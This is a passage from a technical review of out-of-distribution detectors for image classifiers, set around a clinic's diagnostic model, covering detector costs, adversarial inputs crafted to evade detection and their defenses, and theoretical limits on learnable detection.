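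A direct test looks feasible because the OpenOOD networks are public and its software can evaluate a new detector with a few lines of code. A researcher could scan the layer before the logits and several earlier ones, for both high and low activations, and use the validation images to choose the layer and the cap on α. Comparing the result with the Mahalanobis distance on the same layer would show whether searching for a subset improves detection.

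### What the detectors cost

The softmax and energy scores require almost no computation beyond the classifier's usual forward pass. ODIN's temperature scaling needs no extra passes either, but its input perturbation adds a backward pass and a second forward pass, which roughly triples the computation.

Distance-based detectors need one forward pass but must store information about normal inputs. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the Mahalanobis detector stores the class means and one covariance matrix, which take about 25 megabytes at four bytes per number. Nearest neighbor would need about 10 gigabytes to store the features of all 1.2 million ImageNet training pictures, unless the developer kept only a sample. Zhang and colleagues found that nearest neighbor ran orders of magnitude slower than the simplest detectors.

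Part of that time is avoidable. Nearest neighbor scales every feature vector to length 1, and for two such vectors $a$ and $b$

$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

Ranking by cosine similarity therefore gives the same neighbors as ranking by distance. Yang and colleagues report that their cosine-based variant ran three times as fast without losing accuracy.

Subset scanning also needs one forward pass, but the storage it needs depends heavily on the layer. With 1,000 background pictures, the 2,048 features before the logits take up about 8 megabytes. An early convolutional layer with 802,816 nodes takes up about 3.2 gigabytes, though histograms can reduce that amount.

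The search is fast because of the LTSS property, but the published implementation has a large fixed overhead. In the SubsetGAN tests by Cintas and colleagues, a single picture took about a minute, but between 100 and 1,000 pictures, each additional one took about 0.17 seconds. These tests ran on a desktop processor, while Zhang and colleagues timed their detectors on a graphics card, so the times aren't comparable.

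| Detector | Passes through the network | Stored data | Data for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, energy | 1 forward | None | None at $T=1$ |
| ODIN | 2 forward, 1 backward | None | Anomalies, or normal inputs under the rule by Hsu and colleagues |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 1 forward | Class means and covariance | None |
| Nearest neighbor | 1 forward | Training features | Anomalies in OpenOOD, for the number of neighbors |
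| Subset scanning | 1 forward | Background activations or histograms | None for a fixed layer and cap; choosing the best layer has needed anomalies |
| Scanning with ODIN-low | 2 forward, 1 backward | Activations of perturbed background inputs | Anomalies in the skin study |

Collecting the data for the last column may be more work for a clinic than running the computation. Published timings don't include this work, as Park and colleagues note of the setup times in their own comparison.

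## Inputs made to escape detection, and limits on any detector

The anomalous inputs in the shared benchmarks were not designed to fool a detector. A vascular lesion, for example, looks the same whichever detector the clinic uses. But an attacker who knows the detector can adjust an input until the detector misclassifies it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) groups attackers by what they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker targets only the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows which kind of detector is in use but not its parameters. A perfect-knowledge attacker has access to the detector and tries to fool both it and the classifier. Many earlier detectors of adversarial inputs failed when researchers tested them against attackers who knew a detector was in use.

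### Standard detectors under very small changes

In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) altered normal pictures so that a detector would reject them, and anomalous pictures so that it would accept them. In their example, a car's detector accepts an altered picture of a mailbox, which the classifier then labels a stop sign. They had full access to the network but changed each color value by at most one level on a 255-level brightness scale.

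The table gives their results for a DenseNet, averaged over six sets of anomalous images. The traffic signs come from a German dataset with 43 classes.

| Training data | Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered | False-positive rate, unaltered | False-positive rate, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Softmax | 0.985 | 0.733 | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Traffic signs | ODIN | 0.988 | 0.754 | 1.4% | 75.9% |
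| Traffic signs | Mahalanobis | 0.983 | 0.705 | 1.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 0.916 | 0.103 | 51.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 0.939 | 0.285 | 25.8% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 0.885 | 0.325 | 31.0% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 0.719 | 0.024 | 81.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 0.836 | 0.210 | 58.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 0.709 | 0.179 | 53.8% | 95.8% |

On both CIFAR datasets, every detector performed far below chance. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because it would rank unaltered pictures wrongly and an attacker could push the score the other way.

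This is close to a worst case, because the attack altered both groups of pictures. Suppose a picture of a mole has an anomaly score of 0.2, a picture of a bicycle has a score of 0.6, and an attacker can shift any score by 0.25. If the attacker alters both pictures, the mole can score 0.45 and the bicycle 0.35, which reverses their order. If the attacker can alter only the bicycle picture, its score drops to 0.35, which is still higher than the mole's 0.2.

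In another respect, the results may be too favorable to Mahalanobis, because the attack on it ignored the detector's own input perturbation. An attack on the complete procedure might be more effective.

Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary adversarial pictures, which are made to fool only the classifier. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold that accepted 95% of normal pictures, the softmax detector flagged 10.8% of the adversarial ones, Mahalanobis 7.1% and ODIN 4.0%. Random guessing would flag 5%. They argue that such pictures should count as in-distribution, since a slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog. That definition is reasonable, but it leaves users without a warning when such a picture causes a wrong answer.

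### What the defenses recover

The defense that Chen and colleagues propose, ALOE, trains the network on altered normal pictures and on altered pictures from a large collection of outliers. It isn't post-hoc. Their comparison on CIFAR-10 shows how much each ingredient contributes:

| Training method | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.916 | 0.103 |
| Adding outliers | 0.985 | 0.251 |
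| Altering normal pictures, no outliers | 0.872 | 0.667 |
| Altering normal pictures, adding unaltered outliers | 0.978 | 0.784 |
| ALOE | 0.983 | 0.913 |
| ALOE, scored with ODIN | 0.986 | 0.927 |

Training on outliers accounts for most of the gain on unaltered pictures, but it gives little protection against altered ones unless the training alters the outliers too. Even with ALOE and ODIN combined, the false-positive rate was 41.6% on altered pictures, compared with 4.5% on unaltered ones. It rose to 78.5% with changes of up to four brightness levels.

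The defense worked best on traffic signs, where the AUROC under one-level changes was 0.990. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.666, and ALOE lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures from 75.3% to 71.6%. A clinic that has to distinguish many similar-looking diseases would probably see results closer to those for CIFAR-100, because traffic signs are designed to be easy to tell apart.

Later papers still treat the problem as open. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the robustness of these detectors as underexplored and proposes another training-based defense. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) report that current detectors remain highly susceptible to attack, and that ODIN and PRO each resist only one direction of attack.

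If an attacker makes a small change to a bicycle image that raises the model's confidence from 0.40 to 0.90, PRO's search for the lowest nearby confidence may bring it back to 0.40. But if the attacker lowers the confidence on a mole image from 0.95 to 0.50, PRO lowers it further. ODIN raises confidence, so it may undo the second attack but would strengthen the first.

The detector that Stoica and colleagues propose, ROSS, avoids choosing a direction. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and computes a confidence score for each. It then takes the median score $m$ and the median absolute deviation $d$, the typical distance of the scores from their median. With $c$ as the value below which 5% of normal medians fall, the final score is

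$$\min(c, m) + \max(0, m-c)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for stability. Suppose a mole and a bicycle both have a median of 0.8, with $c = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. If the mole's scores have a deviation of 0.02 and the bicycle's 0.10, the mole gets 1.3 and the bicycle 0.9. An input whose median is below $c$ gets no bonus, because some anomalies have scores that are stable but low.

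ROSS needs no retraining, and Stoica and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods by up to 40 percentage points of AUROC under attack. They attribute this resistance partly to the fact that ROSS doesn't use gradients. Avoiding gradients doesn't guarantee protection, because an attacker can optimize a smooth approximation of the score instead. More noise gives more protection but worsens detection on unaltered pictures. Stability is a weak signal by itself, with an average AUROC of 0.705 on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.837 for the median score.

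### Scanning has not faced such an attacker

Speakman and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that an attacker could build the scan score into an attack, and Akinwande and colleagues discussed the idea for speech in 2020. An attacker who knew the score and the cap on α could try to make the p-values look evenly spread, as they do for a normal recording.

They argue that this would be difficult because the attacker would have to account for every layer and all the subsets that could score highest, while keeping the change inaudible. Their attack on Lingvo took about ten hours per recording even without this requirement. The defender could also pick the cap at random for each scan, so the attacker would have to allow for many values.

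These arguments are about how much computation is needed, and they depend on the hardware of 2020. The LTSS property also helps the attacker, because it leaves only as many candidate subsets as there are nodes. Akinwande and colleagues did not run the attack, and no published study appears to have tested scanning against an attacker who knew about it. The AUROCs near 1 for digits and speech were therefore measured against attackers who ignored the detector. Softmax, ODIN and Mahalanobis also looked good before Chen and colleagues tested them, so it would be unwise to assume that scanning is different.

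### Why no detector works against every anomaly

Even without an attacker, there are limits on what a developer can achieve with normal data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, prove several. They call detection learnable if some training procedure, given enough normal data, gets as close as desired to the lowest error that any available detector could reach. It has to do this for every combination of normal and anomalous distributions under consideration. Their main impossibility argument runs as follows:

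1. The training data contain no anomalies. The same normal data therefore produce the same detector, whichever anomalies arrive later and however common they are.
2. Let $\alpha$ be the share of anomalous inputs, $R_{in}$ the detector's error on normal inputs and $R_{out}$ its error on anomalous ones. Its total error is $(1-\alpha)R_{in} + \alpha R_{out}$, which is a straight line as $\alpha$ changes.
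3. If some inputs could come from either source, the best way to treat them depends on $\alpha$. The lowest achievable error then follows a bent line.
4. A straight line can't match a bent one everywhere, so for some values of $\alpha$ the detector stays worse than the best available one, however much normal data it had.
5. If the anomalies can follow any distribution at all, some of them overlap with the normal data. Detection is therefore not learnable in general.

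Suppose 20% of the clinic's normal photographs and 40% of its anomalous ones are so blurry that nobody could tell them apart, and the detector handles all the others correctly. It must either accept all the blurry ones or flag them all. If a fraction $\alpha$ of all photographs are anomalous, accepting gives an error of $0.4\alpha$ and flagging gives $0.2(1-\alpha)$. When 10% are anomalous, accepting is better (4% error versus 18%). When half are anomalous, flagging is better (10% versus 20%). The better choice changes at $\alpha = 1/3$, and normal photographs contain no information about $\alpha$.

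An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC. AUROC doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so the difficulty doesn't come only from demanding that a detector do well at every $\alpha$. Suppose normal photographs are half type A and half type B. Ranking A as more anomalous gives an AUROC of 0.75 if all the anomalies are type A but 0.25 if they are all type B, and the developer can't know which ranking to use.

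A detector can still make errors when normal and anomalous inputs don't overlap. Suppose an input is a single number, normal inputs lie between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and the detector can accept only one unbroken interval. If the anomalies lie between 1 and 2, the detector must either accept them or reject half the normal inputs, and the better choice again depends on $\alpha$. Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for detectors of limited flexibility.

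### When detection is learnable

Detection becomes learnable when the possible anomalies are restricted enough. Fang and colleagues show that it is learnable exactly when a condition they call compatibility holds. For a given source of normal data and any chosen margin, a single detector must come within that margin of the lowest error both on the normal inputs and on every kind of anomaly under consideration. The result applies when the input space is bounded and the number of possible normal distributions is finite.

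When the detector is a neural network and normal and anomalous inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital photographs meet the first requirement. With 3,072 numbers of 256 levels each, there are about $10^{7398}$ possible photographs. In principle, a detector could accept exactly the photographs it had seen in training once these included all the normal ones, but no clinic could collect that many.

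A more useful condition is that every anomaly lies at least some fixed distance from every normal input. If the input space is also bounded and closed, and the classes are learnable, then nearest-neighbor detection can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error. With enough data, almost every new normal input has a close neighbor in the training set and no anomaly does. Fang and colleagues equate this case with far-OOD data. Near-OOD data may overlap with normal data, so detection may not be learnable there. They leave the theory of that case open. Benchmark scores are also lower on near-OOD data, but that alone doesn't show that overlap is the reason.

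Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can vary from case to case. Several negative results become positive if only non-uniform learnability is required. This wouldn't help with the blurry photographs, though, because the choice there depends on $\alpha$ even if the clinic knows the normal distribution exactly.

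These theorems rule out a detector that works for all anomalies, so any guarantee has to rest on assumptions about the anomalies. A clinic may still be able to detect phone pictures or a particular group of diseases.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues also object that confidence scores and feature scores don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. A confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and a feature score measures whether the input's features are far from those of the training data. For example, a classifier trained only on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog a truck, even though the dog came from a different distribution.

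They also argue that the usual remedies don't remove the mismatch:

- **More normal data** reduces a model's uncertainty about its own parameters, which some detectors use as a score. With unlimited normal data that uncertainty would disappear, but anomalies would not.
- **An extra "other" class** works only for familiar kinds of anomaly. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognized bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
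- **Training on outliers** made a CIFAR-10 classifier more than 10% less accurate on familiar classes in a new form, such as corrupted pictures.
- **Larger models** help slowly. Even for a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, a linear classifier trained on labeled normal and anomalous features left an error of more than 5% on a hard test.

Li and colleagues call that last error irreducible for any method that uses the same features. This seems too strong, because a nonlinear rule could separate features that a linear one can't.

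The best reply is that the clinic may not need to know where a photograph came from. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) poses the practical question as whether one can trust the network's output for a particular input, and Stoica and colleagues likewise describe the goal as identifying unsafe predictions. By that standard, a confidence score can be useful even when it is a poor OOD detector. Suppose the clinic's classifier produces these results:

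| Photographs | Number | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, known disease | 900 | 18 |
| Ambiguous, known disease | 90 | 36 |
| Unknown disease | 10 | 10 |

A perfect OOD detector would flag the last ten photographs and catch 10 of the 64 wrong diagnoses. A confidence detector that flagged only the 90 ambiguous photographs would catch 36 of them but miss every unknown disease.

The reply also changes how some of the evidence should be interpreted. Li and colleagues report that a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of the examples from SNLI, a different dataset, at the usual threshold. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have answered many of these examples correctly, in which case it was right to accept them.

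However, the reply doesn't help with unknown diseases. Every diagnosis the classifier can give for them is wrong, so detecting an OOD input and detecting a wrong diagnosis are the same task. If the network is confident and the features look familiar, confidence and feature scores miss these cases. In the example, nobody would check the ten patients with an unknown disease.

The same objection applies to subset scanning and ODIN, because neither measures where an input came from. Scanning early layers may help detect images from new cameras or images with adversarial noise, but it doesn't give the network features for a disease it has never had to recognize.
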